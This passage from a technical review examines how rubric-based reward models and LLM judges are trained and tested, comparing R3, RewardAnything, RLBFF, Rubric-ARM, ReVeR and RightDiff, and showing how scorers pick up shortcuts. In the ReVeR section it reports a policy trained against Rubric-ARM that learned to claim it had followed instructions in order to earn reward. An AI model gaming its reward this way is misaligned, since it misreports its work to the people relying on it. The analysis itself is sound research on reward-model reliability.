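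The comments that Wang and colleagues used come closest to the rule, since people often praise one aspect of a response and criticise another. But the agreement filter leaves an average of only 1.27 principles per comment, so at most 27% of the remaining comments supply more than one. Loosening the filter is not an easy solution, because conflicting grades only help if they are reliable enough to learn from. A looser threshold kept 95,000 examples instead of 33,000, but accuracy fell from 76.3% to 72.3% on JudgeBench, a benchmark that mostly tests whether a judge can pick the correct response. A stricter threshold kept 11,000 examples and gave 73.7%.

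### What happens without the rubric

Training a second scorer on the same data without rubrics gives an estimate of how much the rubrics contribute. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, accuracy on RABench fell from 81.9% to 67.4%. Accuracy on coding prompts fell most, from 81.9% to 57.5%. RABench uses pairs of responses, so guessing would give 50%. The scorer without principles therefore kept 17.4 of the 31.9 points above chance, or 55%.

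The corresponding experiment by Anugraha and colleagues is harder to interpret. Removing the rubric lowered their 14-billion-parameter scorer from 83.5% to 76.3% on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. But their rubric for pairwise comparisons names no criteria, so missing criteria can hardly explain the drop. The scorer without rubrics also did worse than the 81.5% that the same Qwen3 model scored before they trained it. A disrupted prompt format is a more likely cause.

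PrincipleBench, which Wang and colleagues built from human labels, has 487 pairs in which one response satisfies a stated principle and the other does not. Their scorer chose the correct response in 91.6% of pairs. A conventional reward model, which learned from people's overall preferences between similar responses and was not given the principle, reached 89.5%, or ten fewer pairs. Their scorer's advantage comes mainly from principles such as avoiding repetition (100% against 89.7%) and clarity (90.6% against 84.4%). The conventional model was slightly better on factual accuracy.

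PrincipleBench therefore resembles the top row of the constructed example. The team did not specifically select pairs in which the principle favours the worse response, so the response that satisfies the principle is usually the better one overall, and a high score is weak evidence that a scorer follows principles.

The same two models are further apart on RM-Bench (83.6% against 78.5%) and JudgeBench (76.3% against 68.9%). Part of this gap comes from the principles that Wang and colleagues supplied at test time. In the safety part of RM-Bench, the principle is "safety compliance" for prompts that call for a refusal and "compliance with prompt instructions" for prompts that deserve an answer. This hints at which kind of response the benchmark favours, and the conventional model is not given the hint. When the team used "accuracy of information" as the principle for every prompt, the scorer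 fell to 81.9% on RM-Bench, and about two thirds of that fall came from safety prompts.

JudgeBench's reasoning questions are a stranger case. The published list gives their principle as "ethical compliance", under which the scorer was right on 74.5% of them, compared with 69.4% under "accuracy of information". Unless the list contains a mistake, the improvement did not come from the meaning of "ethical compliance".

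Training on varied principles may help even a developer who needs only one. Wang and colleagues also trained a scorer on helpfulness alone, and it reached 79.9% on RM-Bench. The scorer trained on many principles but restricted to accuracy at test time scored two points higher. However, it scored half a point lower on JudgeBench, and the two scorers apply different principles. The advantage over a conventional reward model on RM-Bench also shrank from 5.1 points to 1.1 with a smaller base model of 8 billion parameters.

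The comments may contain another shortcut, like the one in the middle row of the example. If people mostly mention repetition when it annoys them, the scorer can predict "no" from the principle's name alone. Wang and colleagues tried giving each principle equal numbers of yes and no answers, which lowered accuracy on RM-Bench to 81.5% and left JudgeBench unchanged. Balancing also discarded about half of the data, so the result is inconclusive. These benchmarks would hardly reveal the shortcut, because they compare two responses, usually under the same principle, and a habit of answering "no" to that principle lowers both scores without changing their order.

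The largest loss that Yu and colleagues report came from replacing reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The fine-tuned model reached only 62.3% on RABench, well below the untrained model's 71.3%. They conclude that models tend to memorise under fine-tuning but generalise under reinforcement learning. The cause may instead be that the examples contain scores and rankings but no reasoning, so fine-tuning may have taught the model to grade without thinking first. The finished scorer did eight points worse with its reasoning switched off. When Anugraha and colleagues fine-tuned without reasoning, their scorer fell below the untrained model, to 71.2% on RM-Bench, but fine-tuning with reasoning improved it.

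### What was new in the tests

Anugraha and colleagues state that every test example has an unseen rubric or prompt, so they have no set of familiar rubrics from which to estimate how much accuracy drops when the rubric is new. Their claim is also weaker for the pairwise and binary tests, where the prompts are new but the rubric follows the same template as in training.

The FeedbackBench results are a better test of new criteria, because the benchmark has 1,000 rubrics that do not overlap with the training data. Performance is measured by Kendall's tau, which rates the agreement between two rankings from −1 to 1. Training raised it from 0.67 to 0.72 for the 14-billion-parameter model. But FeedbackBench is the test portion of a collection that also supplied 9% of the training examples, so its rubrics are similar in style to those used in training, and its scores probably follow similar patterns.

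On news summaries with human scores, the results were mixed. Tau rose from 0.31 to 0.33 for coherence and from 0.34 to 0.37 for relevance, but accuracy in judging whether a summary is faithful to the article fell from 70.2% to 68.5%, and from 75.9% to 66.7% in the 4-billion-parameter version. The 7-billion-parameter *Prometheus 2* did best on FeedbackBench, at 0.79, but reached only 0.12 for coherence and 0.16 for relevance. Anugraha and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of specialisation, though FeedbackBench also partly resembles their own scorer's training data.

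RABench holds out all 50 of its principles from training and takes its prompts from a different source than the training set. Two people also checked each ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept only those that both accepted. But the same team wrote all 200 principles, and the same method produced the responses and rankings in both sets. A scorer that has learned the habits of the judges that produced the rankings therefore has an advantage on RABench unrelated to the principles. GPT-4.1, which scored 82.5%, and DeepSeek-V3, which scored 80.7%, have a similar advantage because both helped to set the correct answers.

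PrincipleBench holds out prompts and responses, but not principles. Wang and colleagues took the prompts and responses from a part of the source data that they never used for training. Principles such as "avoidance of repetition", however, appear in both the training and test sets.

Wang and colleagues also tested the other two teams' scorers on PrincipleBench. R3 scored 67.2% and RewardAnything 73.5%, far below the 89.5% of the reward model that received no principle. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because R3 and RewardAnything judge two responses together and are marked correct only if they are right in both orders. They are also much smaller, with 14 and 8 billion parameters against 70 billion. But the team's own reasoning scorer, which grades one response at a time, also scored lower, at 83.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models focus on correctness and neglect other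 qualities. This does not fit their results well, because the reasoning scorer also did worse on factual accuracy (84.0% against 89.4%) and was weakest on science and mathematics prompts.

### The same pairs under different principles

The most direct evidence that a finished scorer responds to its principle comes from an experiment by Yu and colleagues on the hardest pairs in RM-Bench, where one response is correct and concise and the other is wrong but detailed and well formatted. They kept the pairs the same and varied the principle from one based only on length to one based only on correctness. RewardAnything chose the correct response 82.5% of the time when only correctness counted, 81.6% when length served as a tie-breaker, and notably less often when the principle weighted the two equally. A scorer with a fixed standard of quality could not produce these differences, because the responses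 were the same. However, the benchmark always counts the correct response as the right choice, so the accuracy figures do not directly measure how well the scorer follows a principle that favours length.

Training rubrics with several criteria should state which criteria take priority, or different score-givers may resolve the same conflict in different ways. In one comparison, on pairs where accuracy and detail conflict, a principle that asked for accurate and detailed responses without ranking the two could do worse than the vague "Good responses are preferred." The best results came from a principle that put correctness first and explained when detail should count.

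All these principles differ in meaning as well as wording, so the experiment cannot show how the scorer reacts to a paraphrase. Yu and colleagues list sensitivity to phrasing and principles written to manipulate the scorer as open questions. Their training data may offer little protection, since it averages only about 27 examples per principle (4,000 examples for 150 principles) and they describe no rewording. The principles in *RLBFF* vary more naturally in wording because different comments use "correctness", "accuracy" and "accuracy of information" for much the same thing. But Wang and colleagues did not test whether swapping these terms changes a score.

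The main design rule is also untested at this scale. With 12,000 scores, a developer could grade 12,000 responses under one rubric each, or 3,000 responses under four conflicting rubrics each. The second set should make the scorer rely more on the rubric, but it has fewer examples of how responses vary. None of the three teams compared two such sets of equal size.

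## Having a model write the rubrics

R3, RewardAnything and RLBFF gave their scorers a rubric or principle with every example. Writing detailed criteria by hand for tens of thousands of prompts is expensive, so many scorers from 2025 and 2026 use a generator to write criteria for each prompt and a judge to apply them to the responses. Like the judge, the generator can overfit, by learning to write criteria that pick the right winner in its training data but have little to do with what the prompt requires.

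### Training the generator and the judge

The OpenRubrics dataset supplied training data for several of these scorers. For each prompt, a large teacher model compared a preferred response with a rejected one and wrote criteria that distinguish them. The developers then fine-tuned a smaller generator to produce those criteria from the prompt alone, and separately fine-tuned a judge to compare two responses under a rubric. Together, the generator and judge form a scorer called Rubric-RM. The generator learns to imitate the teacher's criteria and gets no signal about whether they help the judge.

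Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, add that signal. Their scorer, Rubric-ARM, starts with similar fine-tuning of two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, which then take turns at reinforcement learning. While the judge trains, the generator stays fixed. The judge earns a reward for choosing the response that the dataset marks as preferred, and a further reward for going through the criteria in the required format. Then the judge stays fixed while the generator trains. The generator writes a rubric $r$, the judge uses it to make a choice $o$, and the generator's reward is

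$$R(r)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } o=o^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $o^*$ is the preferred response.

The judge trains first in each round because its updates are less noisy. The rubric is fixed during those updates, so only the judge's own uncertainty adds noise. The generator's updates also vary because different rubrics give the judge different chances of being right. Xu and colleagues prove that the generator's updates are noisier early in training, under an assumption about the relative size of the two models' gradients.

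The generator's reward depends only on the judge's final choice. A rubric that lists the task's requirements therefore gets the same reward as one that names an incidental feature of the preferred response, as long as both lead the judge to choose that response.

### A rubric that fits only one pair

In this constructed example, a user asks for a notice in Spanish that announces a shop's closing date and explains how to claim a refund. A teacher model receives responses A and B, with a label marking A as preferred. Both are in Spanish and give the date, and neither explains how to claim a refund. Only A thanks the customers, so the obvious criterion to write from this pair is "thanks the customers". Responses C and D come later, from other models.

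| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Spanish | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gives the closing date | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Explains refunds | no | no | yes | no |
| Thanks the customers | yes | no | no | yes |
| **Score on the criterion from the pair** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score on the three criteria from the instruction** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The criterion from the pair correctly ranks A above B, but it also ranks D, an English notice with no refund instructions, above C, which does everything the user asked. The three criteria from the instruction rank C first and D last but cannot separate A from B. Under Rubric-ARM's reward, they would do about as well as random guessing on the training pair, while "thanks the customers" would earn the full reward.

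In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) raise this objection to OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM, both of which they helped to build. Neither generator sees the responses when it writes a rubric for a new prompt, so it cannot copy a difference between them. But each has learned what usually separated responses to similar prompts in its training data. If nearly all of those responses were in the right language, the generator has had little training in mentioning language, and its rubrics will miss the fault when a weaker model answers in the wrong one.

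### Criteria from the instruction alone

ReVeR, the scorer that Liu and Wang propose instead, uses two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models. The generator reads only the instruction. It reasons about what the user wants and how a response could fail, then writes criteria of two kinds. Hard rules, such as a word limit, are either met or unmet. Principles, such as clarity, get a score from 0 to 100. The judge grades each response on its own and can run short Python programs, for example to count words. If a response meets $h$ of the hard rules and its scores on the principles average $\bar p$, the total is

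$$S=h+\frac{\bar p}{101}.$$

The second term is always below 1, so a response that meets more hard rules always wins, and principles only break ties.

A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced the training examples. It wrote each rubric without seeing either response, then graded the two responses in separate sessions without knowing which one was preferred. Liu and Wang kept an example only if the preferred response scored higher, which happened in 30,310 of 41,388 pairs. This filter cannot change what a rubric contains, but it favours rubrics that give the two responses different scores. It would reject the three sensible criteria for the shop notice, because responses A and B tie on them. Only 5.2% of all pairs tied, so the effect is probably small.

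After this fine-tuning, Liu and Wang trained the generator further with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 if the preferred response scored strictly higher and 0 otherwise. They used three measures to compare the scorer, before and after this step, with the two earlier scorers.

Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the scorer picks the preferred response, averaged over eleven sets of pairs.

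Fidelity is how closely the generated criteria match experts' criteria. The test used RubricBench, for which experts wrote rubrics from the instruction alone. Each generator wrote three rubrics for each of 419 chat prompts and 123 instruction-following prompts, and the benchmark's automatic matcher decided which criteria were equivalent to an expert's. F1 combines the share of expert criteria that the generator found with the share of its own criteria that match an expert's.

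To measure policy quality, Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against each scorer and averaged the results on four benchmarks. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). DPO trains the policy on pairs of better and worse responses that the scorer picks. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The policy averaged 53.9 before training.

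| Scorer | Preference accuracy (%) | F1, chat | F1, instruction following | Policy, DPO | Policy, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM, 8B | 63.9 | 22.8 | 32.2 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B | 66.3 | 23.6 | 34.9 | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR, 4B, fine-tuned only | 68.1 | 32.1 | 46.3 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, 4B, after generator training by reinforcement | 69.1 | 27.0 | 38.1 | 57.4 | 57.4 |

ReVeR's lead in accuracy comes entirely from the four sets that test instruction following, where its final version averages 69.1% and Rubric-ARM 57.3%. On the other seven, Rubric-ARM leads by 71.5% to 69.2%. Some of ReVeR's lead comes from running code rather than from better criteria. One prompt asked for a response with at least 15 letter p's, and both scorers wrote a rule for this. ReVeR's judge used code to count 16 in one response and 13 in the other. Rubric-ARM's judge, which cannot run code,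 chose the wrong response every time. TIR-Judge, which runs code as ReVeR's judge does, scored 83.0% to ReVeR's 83.3% on pairs built from IFEval, a set of prompts with constraints that a program can check.

In another case, the criteria themselves were wrong. A user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. Rubric-ARM's rubric required multiplying an annual amount by the number of years, though the user had not mentioned an annual amount. ReVeR's rubric required the response to ask for the missing figures or state its assumptions.

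### What reinforcement learning did to the rubrics

Reinforcement learning lowered ReVeR's fidelity because the generator earned no reward when two responses tied. Two responses often meet the same hard rules, but they rarely get exactly the same score on a principle, so the generator learned to write more principles. On instruction-following prompts, the share of hard rules fell from 66.1% to 52.5%. The generator dropped expert criteria such as writing entirely in Spanish and added principles about general qualities such as accuracy.

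The change reduced ties on these prompts from 4.1% to 1.4% of pairs. But when principles decided the outcome, the scorer was right only 46.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% when hard rules did. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.0 point with one judgment per response and 0.3 points with five, and these gains come from a single training run.

The fidelity test also has limits. Experts wrote the reference rubrics from the instruction alone, which suits ReVeR's approach, and the matcher can reject a criterion just for being more specific than the reference. For the prompt "how to drink water", the number of matching criteria in one sampled rubric fell from three to one after reinforcement learning, although the criteria stayed on topic. Part of the measured loss of fidelity may therefore be a change in style.

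Even so, matching expert criteria seems to matter when a prompt has explicit requirements. On instruction-following prompts, the final version of ReVeR chose correctly in 37.0% of pairs when its rubric matched no expert criterion, and in 72.0% when it matched three. Some of this difference could arise because the prompts with more matches were easier. Chat prompts showed no such pattern, with accuracy staying between 45% and 58%.

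A more accurate scorer can train a worse policy. Rubric-ARM is more accurate than Rubric-RM, yet the policy trained against it with GRPO learned to claim that it had followed the instructions and ended below the untrained policy. The results don't show that fidelity is a better guide to how well a scorer trains a policy. The more faithful version of ReVeR trained the slightly better policy under DPO, but the less faithful version did under GRPO. The choice of benchmarks also favours ReVeR, since three of the four test explicit instructions. The fourth, Arena-Hard, uses open-ended requests, and there the GRPO policy trained against Rubric-ARM scored highest, even after a correction for style.

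### Criteria written for the pair at hand

A generator can instead read both responses before writing each rubric. The criteria then only have to show which of the two is better, so it doesn't matter if they would misjudge other responses.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, built such a generator. Their teacher model first analysed each response, quoting evidence for its strengths and faults, and then turned the differences into a short list of criteria. The team kept the criteria if a judge using them chose the preferred response, and trained the generator on only 3,000 examples. With its rubrics, a prompted Qwen3-8B judge averaged 85.8% across the benchmarks RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. A Qwen3-8B judge averaged 76.4% with no rubric and 79.0% with rubrics from a generator whose teacher had skipped the analysis. Both teachers saw the responses, so the 6.8-point gap between their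 generators measures the value of the analysis.

One of their examples resembles the shop notice. The user asks for an executive summary of a company. The preferred response is a short paragraph, and the rejected one is a long, formatted report that stops mid-sentence. The generator wrote two hard rules, that the summary must be complete and that it must not contain headings or bullet points nobody requested. Completeness is a fair requirement for any summary. The rule against headings correctly favours the preferred response in this pair, but it would fail a good summary that used them.

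The accuracy figures may also overstate the quality of the criteria. The teacher knew which response was preferred when it wrote the criteria, so a generator trained on its output could learn to pick a winner first and then write criteria to justify the choice. In that case, much of the improvement would come from the generator acting as a second trained judge.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed the training data in *RIGHTDIFF* to prevent this. A teacher model that was not shown which response was preferred listed the differences between the two, with quotations, and marked each one as material (such as a factual error) or immaterial (usually length and formatting). In a separate step, it turned the material differences into criteria without access to the full responses. The trained scorer, RightDiff, performs all these steps in one pass before it chooses a response. With 8 billion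 parameters, it scored 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 82.7% and 70.0% for Rubric-RM and 78.3% and 66.2% for Rubric-ARM. A policy trained on its choices with DPO averaged 48.7 on two chat benchmarks, compared with 47.1 when trained on Rubric-RM's choices and 40.3 before training.

Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding only the final choice did damage. They counted how often the scorer picked the right response without citing the differences in a reference list. This rose from 11.5% to 21.6% under such a reward, while accuracy rose slightly on RewardBench (84.2% to 85.4%) and fell on RM-Bench (73.5% to 71.8%). Their remedy multiplies the reward for a correct choice by a measure of how well the scorer's reasons match the reference list:

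$$R=R_{\text{out}}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)}s_{ij}.$$

Here $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise, $K$ is the number of items in the reference list, and $s_{ij}$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the scorer's claim $i$ matches item $j$. Each claim can match only one item, which stops a vague claim from earning credit several times. Only the first $K$ claims count. Without that limit, the scorer listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

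With the full reward, unsupported correct choices fell to 5.1%. Some decrease was inevitable because the training rewards agreement with reference lists, but the training did not guarantee the rise to 76.1% on RM-Bench. ReVeR and RightDiff derive their criteria in opposite ways, but in both, the stated reasons for the verdict got worse when only the verdict was rewarded, and overall accuracy barely reflected this.

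### When a generated rubric lowers accuracy

A judge may do better with no rubric than with a generated one. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2. A prompted Qwen3-8B judge scored 57.0% on RewardBench 2 without a rubric, 50.6% with rubrics it wrote itself, and 51.6% with rubrics from Rubric-ARM's generator. Rubric-ARM's own judge also did better without the generator, scoring 62.0% without it and 60.8% with it on RewardBench 2, and 85.5% and 79.4% on RewardBench. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger judge, self-written rubrics made little difference on RewardBench 2 (68.3% without, 68.7% with) and lowered its RewardBench score by 1.7 points.

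These averages combine gains and losses. Rubric-ARM's rubrics lowered the Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy on safety from 69.6% to 41.1% but raised it on precise instruction following from 30.0% to 39.4%. ReVeR also does best on instruction following. When a prompt asks for a particular length or format, the generator can write those clear requirements into the rubric. If it does the same with a harmful request, the rubric could penalise a refusal, because a good response should not meet the request's stated requirements.

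Yue and colleagues blame writing rubrics from the prompt alone, which Liu and Wang recommend. When a model sorted the Qwen3-8B judge's failures by cause, the most common was a missing criterion, at 34.2%. But the generator may miss a criterion either because it did not see the responses or because it learned from pairs that did not differ in that respect. Yue and colleagues did not give the same generator access to the responses, so their experiment does not show which explanation is right.

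Eval-Skill replaces the rubric for each prompt with one set of written instructions for a whole domain, called a skill. Each skill combines a procedure for comparing responses with principles for particular situations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash drafts several versions from a judge's attempts at 100 labelled examples, and the method keeps the version that does best on those examples. No model's weights change. With these skills, the prompted Qwen3-8B judge's score on RewardBench 2 rose from 57.0% to 70.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 68.3% to 86.8%.

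A skill can overfit to a domain, much as a rubric can overfit to a pair. The test examples come from the same benchmark domains as the 100 labelled ones, so a skill can pick up a benchmark's conventions as well as sound principles of judging. Transfer to other domains is a harder test. Between three sets of mathematics and reasoning pairs, all six transfers raised the judge's accuracy, by 10% to 32% relative to the judge without a skill. Between five sets covering chat, factual accuracy and related qualities, 13 of the 20 transfers made the judge worse. The largest loss, 21%, came when a judge assessing answers to factual questions used a skill for spotting off-topic responses.

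*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment at DeepSeek that is often relevant to claims that better criteria would solve the problem. The team gave prompted judges either principles the judges had written themselves or a filtered set from GPT-4o.

| Judge and test | No principles | Self-written | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
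| GPT-4o, difficult chat pairs | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, IFEval pairs | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, difficult chat pairs | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, IFEval pairs | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Self-written principles helped in only one of the four cases, while filtered ones helped in all four. But the filter kept a principle only if GPT-4o's scores under it agreed with the correct answer for that example, and nobody has that answer when grading a new response. The filtered results therefore show how much suitable principles could help, but not how to obtain them. Filtering by the correct answer could also let through a principle like "thanks the customers".

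### One comparison or many

For a single comparison between chat responses, the evidence favours reading the pair before writing the rubric. Among 4-billion-parameter versions, RightDiff scored 89.7% on RewardBench's chat pairs, against 85.4% for ReVeR. It also led by 81.0% to 76.1% on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs and by 71.2% to 65.9% on RM-Bench's chat pairs. These figures use ReVeR's better version on each test. Both teams also tested Rubric-ARM, and their results for it differ by at most 1.4 points, so the comparison is reasonable, although ReVeR and RightDiff use different base models and training data.

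Reinforcement learning needs a consistent standard for judging many responses to the same prompt. If each comparison has its own rubric, response A can beat B on accuracy, B can beat C on clarity, and C can beat A on brevity, which leaves no best response to reward. Scores under one shared rubric cannot form such a loop. The shared rubric also has to cover faults that no response has shown yet, because the policy will change during training. This is the stronger argument for deriving criteria from the instruction. ReVeR's policy results are consistent with it but do not prove it, because ReVeR also differs from the pairwise scorers in its base model, use of code and form of reward.

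None of these teams ran a direct test, which would train two rubric generators on the same prompts, showing the teacher the responses for one generator and only the instruction for the other. The same judge would then use both sets of rubrics to evaluate new responses from models whose outputs were not in the training pairs.

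## Choosing the responses to train on

A scorer learns to apply a rubric by training on graded responses. Those responses also contain signs of who wrote them and how, and the scorer can learn to base its scores on those signs instead of on quality.

In a constructed example, a developer collects 100 responses, half from a strong model and half from a weak one. Graders approve 40 of the strong model's responses and 10 of the weak model's. A scorer that recognises the strong model's style and approves everything written in it is right 80 times out of 100 without checking any criteria. A random train-test split won't expose this, because the same two models wrote the test responses. But the scorer would be useless as a reward model, because it would be comparing responses from a single policy, which all share a style, and would give them all the same verdict.

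The developer could keep only 10 good and 10 bad responses from each model. Knowing which model wrote a response would then no longer help to predict its grade, but the developer would have to discard 60 of the 100 graded responses. Having a strong model write bad responses on purpose creates another cue that predicts the grade, although it seems less wasteful.

### Responses written to order

The training set for *Prometheus* has 1,000 rubrics with 20 instructions each. GPT-4 wrote five responses to every instruction, one for each score from 1 to 5, and feedback to match. The prompt stated the score that each response should get. The label is therefore the score GPT-4 was asked to aim for rather than a judgement of the finished response.

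This design gives exactly 20,000 examples of each score, so favouring a common grade, as the essay scorer did, gains the scorer nothing. The team also aimed for responses of similar length at every score so that the scorer would not learn to reward length.

But GPT-4 is a capable writer imitating a poor one. If a rubric asks whether an email is formal enough to send to a manager, GPT-4 might fill the email with slang when asked for a 1, whereas a person who misjudges the tone might write something polite but slightly too familiar. A scorer could learn to recognise GPT-4's imitation of each score and still misjudge ordinary mistakes.

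The reference answers may offer another shortcut. GPT-4 wrote two responses meant to earn the top score, and one of them became the reference answer that the scorer sees. A scorer might therefore do well just by measuring how closely a response resembles the reference.

FeedbackBench cannot reveal either shortcut, because GPT-4 wrote its responses in the same way, even for the unseen rubrics. The scorer agreed with human graders far less on FLASK, whose responses came from ordinary chat models, than on a test that drew partly on FeedbackBench. A shortcut would produce such a drop in agreement, but the two tests also used different rubrics and graders. To separate these causes, the same people would have to grade both responses written to order and ordinary responses to the same instructions.

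### When newer models write the responses

Even natural responses go out of date as stronger models are released. Singh and colleagues measured how much this harms judges trained on verdicts about which of two answers is correct. They used DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Nine open models answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, the four weaker models were right 17–26% of the time and the five stronger ones 42–50%. The weaker group represents the models that exist when a judge is trained, and the stronger group represents those released later.

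Both answers in a pair come from the same model, which rules out the writer cue in the constructed example. This also reduces the usable data, because a question qualifies only if some of the model's answers to it are right and some are wrong. Depending on the model, 36% to 65% of the DeepScaleR questions qualified. The team used the same questions for both groups so that differences between questions would not distort the comparison.

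The judges started from Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B or Mistral Small 24B. GPT-4o generated example verdicts with explanations. The judges were trained in one of three ways: ordinary fine-tuning on the correct verdicts, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect verdicts, or both. There are MMLU-Pro results for only the two Mistral models.

In the table, as before, "old" means answers from the weaker group and "new" means answers from the stronger group. All values are differences in consistent accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies. The first four rows use questions that were not used in training.

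| Measure | Definition | DeepScaleR, average | DeepScaleR, range | MMLU-Pro, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | $A_{new}(J_{old})-A_{old}(J_{old})$ | −3.6 | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Refresh advantage | $A_{new}(J_{new})-A_{new}(J_{old})$ | +4.1 | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| Backward compatibility | $A_{old}(J_{new})-A_{old}(J_{old})$ | −1.1 | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
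| Compatibility shift | $A_{old}(J_{new})-A_{new}(J_{new})$ | −1.6 | −3.4 to +1.9 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Question generalisation | Accuracy on unseen questions minus accuracy on training questions, with new samples of the kind of answer the judge trained on | −4.9 | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.1 |

Every judge trained on old answers did worse on new ones, and Singh and colleagues conclude that such judges struggle with the output of newer models. However, the three base models showed nearly the same drop on DeepScaleR before any training, averaging 3.5 points. The weakness therefore existed before the judges were trained on old answers, and the training did not remove it.

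Training on new answers did remove it. On DeepScaleR, judges trained and tested on new answers were on average half a point more accurate than judges trained and tested on old ones. It seems more likely that the judges trained on old answers lacked a skill than that they had learned a misleading cue. Stronger models probably make subtler mistakes, and a judge has to be trained on some of them to catch them.

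The loss on unseen questions looks much more like overfitting. Before training, the base models' scores on the two sets of DeepScaleR questions differed by an average of 0.3 points. After training, the average gap was 4.9 points. The largest gap was for the 24-billion-parameter judge trained on new answers with the combined recipe, which scored 81.3% on familiar questions and 71.1% on unseen ones. The test answers were new in both cases, so the judge cannot have memorised them. It had probably learned the solutions to the training problems, and could then mark a new answer without following the reasoning.

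Refreshing the answers helped little under ordinary fine-tuning on DeepScaleR (0.3 to 2.0 points) and more when the recipe included DPO (4.0 to 7.6 points). The DeepScaleR results don't support Singh and colleagues' claim that larger judges benefit more. They cite a gain of 7.6 points for the 24-billion-parameter model with DPO, but their table shows a gain of 4.4 points, about the same as the 4.3 points for Ministral 8B. The 7.6-point gain was for Ministral 8B under the combined recipe. The larger judge did gain slightly more on MMLU-Pro.

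A developer can also update an existing judge instead of starting again. Singh and colleagues took their DPO judges trained on old DeepScaleR answers and trained them further on new ones. These are the accuracies on unseen questions:

| Trained on | Llama 8B, new answers | Ministral 8B, new answers | Mistral 24B, new answers | Llama 8B, old answers | Ministral 8B, old answers | Mistral 24B, old answers |
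|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 33.9 | 54.9 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 56.4 | 68.6 |
| Old, then new | 37.2 | 54.8 | 66.1 | 40.1 | 55.3 | 66.8 |
| New answers | 40.9 | 59.2 | 69.7 | 39.6 | 57.2 | 66.3 |

In Singh and colleagues' table, retraining from scratch beat updating by 3.7 to 4.3 points on new answers for all three models. On old answers, updating was half a point better for two models and 1.9 points worse for the third. These results don't support their claim that updating works almost as well as retraining for Ministral and Mistral. But the updated judges were trained for only one pass through the new answers, and the retrained ones for three, so longer updating might close the gap. The study did not include a judge trained on old and new answers shuffled together, which is the more obvious way to mix them.

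These judges learned from verdicts, but a rubric-trained scorer also has to handle changes in the responses and the questions, and it can memorise familiar questions in the same way. Its losses may differ in size. If a criterion states the right dose of bicarbonate, the scorer doesn't have to find a subtle error in the calculation, so newer responses might cause smaller losses. The study doesn't estimate the losses for a criterion such as "explains the reasoning clearly".

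### A cue left by manufactured errors

Developers also make faulty examples by inserting an error into otherwise sound work. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that judges can learn to recognise traces that the insertion leaves. Their judges read the log of an AI agent playing a text game about finding and moving household objects, and name the step where the agent went wrong.

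The benchmark's developers created each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. Something about how the run resumed left the later steps with actions and observations but none of the agent's reasoning. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the faulty step in 310 of the 311 logs (99.7%), even though it ignores the content of that reasoning.

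Xu and Gao fine-tuned two Qwen models on these labels, twice each, and tested them on tasks not used in training. The resulting judges scored 99.7–100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. To remove the cue, Xu and Gao had DeepSeek V4 Pro fill each empty reasoning field after the error with a sentence giving a purpose for the action. This left the error in place but extended the reasoning to the last of the 30 steps.

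| Judge | Original logs (%) | Reasoning added after the error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, fine-tuned, two runs | 100.0 and 99.7 | 2.3 and 0.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned, two runs | 99.7 and 99.7 | 64.0 and 68.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, not fine-tuned | 51.4 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2 | 48.2 |

The fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points, while the others lost at most 9. To check whether the added text was itself confusing, Xu and Gao also tried it on a simple word-counting classifier that processes each step separately and cannot detect where the reasoning stops. The classifier lost only 9 points.

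Another control added one generic sentence to every step after the error, which lowered the fine-tuned judges' performance by between 1 and 59 points. Adding the same sentence before the error did not lower performance in the two judges tested, and neither did rewording the faulty step. The drop therefore depended on where the sentence was added.

When the last step with reasoning moved, at most 8.4% of the judges' answers moved with it, so the judges had not learned simply to pick that step. Most of the other correct answers they lost moved to different steps after the error. The judges' dependence on the last step with reasoning showed in their lower accuracy, and a developer who checked only whether their answers followed that step would have missed it.

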